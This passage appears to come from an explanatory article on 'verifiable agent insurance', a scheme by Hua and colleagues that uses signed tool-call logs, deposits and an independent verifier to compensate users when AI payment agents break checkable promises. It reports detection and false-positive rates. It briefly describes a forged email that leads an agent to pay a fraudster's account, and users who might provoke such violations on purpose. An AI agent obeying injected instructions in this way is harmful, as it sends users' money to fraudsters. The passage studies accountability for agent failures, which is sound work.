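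Hua and colleagues have built and tested a more specific system, called verifiable agent insurance. It works as follows:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as "no payments to merchants outside this list". It deposits money to back the promise, and a program on a blockchain holds the deposit.
2. The system records each tool call and each approval. After every record, it sends the user a signed code computed from all the records so far, so that nobody can alter them later without the change showing.
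3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, with a small deposit to discourage unfounded ones.
4. The provider has three days to send the records to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the records don't match the signed codes, the user wins.
5. The verifier checks the records against the promise. If the agent broke it, the user receives a fixed payment.

The fourth step deals with much of the problem of proof, because losing the evidence doesn't help a provider win a dispute. But it works only if the provider installed the recording software honestly.

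The researchers tested the system on three sets of agent tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. Many of the missed runs depended on permissions that appeared only in ordinary conversation, which simple software couldn't interpret. When the researchers changed the agents to record such information in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8 percent. The false-positive rate was 6.7 percent before the change and 7.4 percent after it, which is high for a system that pays out automatically.

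The insurance could work well for the forged email. If the provider had promised to pay only the account in the hotel's original listing, the records would show that the agent paid a different one. The same check would find nothing wrong in the case of the fake hotel. The system covers only rules that software can verify from the records, and a promise such as "never pay a dishonest hotel" requires judgement about the world outside them.

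The fixed payment could also be too small or too large. A payment of €100 would leave the Lisbon user €300 short. If it were €1,000, a dishonest user could send the agent a forged email, let it pay €400 to a friend's account and collect €1,000 from the provider. Hua and colleagues accept that users may provoke violations deliberately, because they think an agent should keep its promises anyway. No current model is reliable enough for a provider to accept that risk comfortably, so payments would probably have to stay at or below the user's actual loss. Even then, an insurer would need to check whether the user and the fraudster were working together.

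Insurers also prefer losses that don't all happen at once. House fires are mostly independent, but a message that deceives one agent may deceive thousands of others running on the same model. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a provider deposits enough to pay ten claims, and later claims wait until it adds more money. If one forged email deceived the agents of 1,000 users in a weekend, 990 of those users would be waiting.
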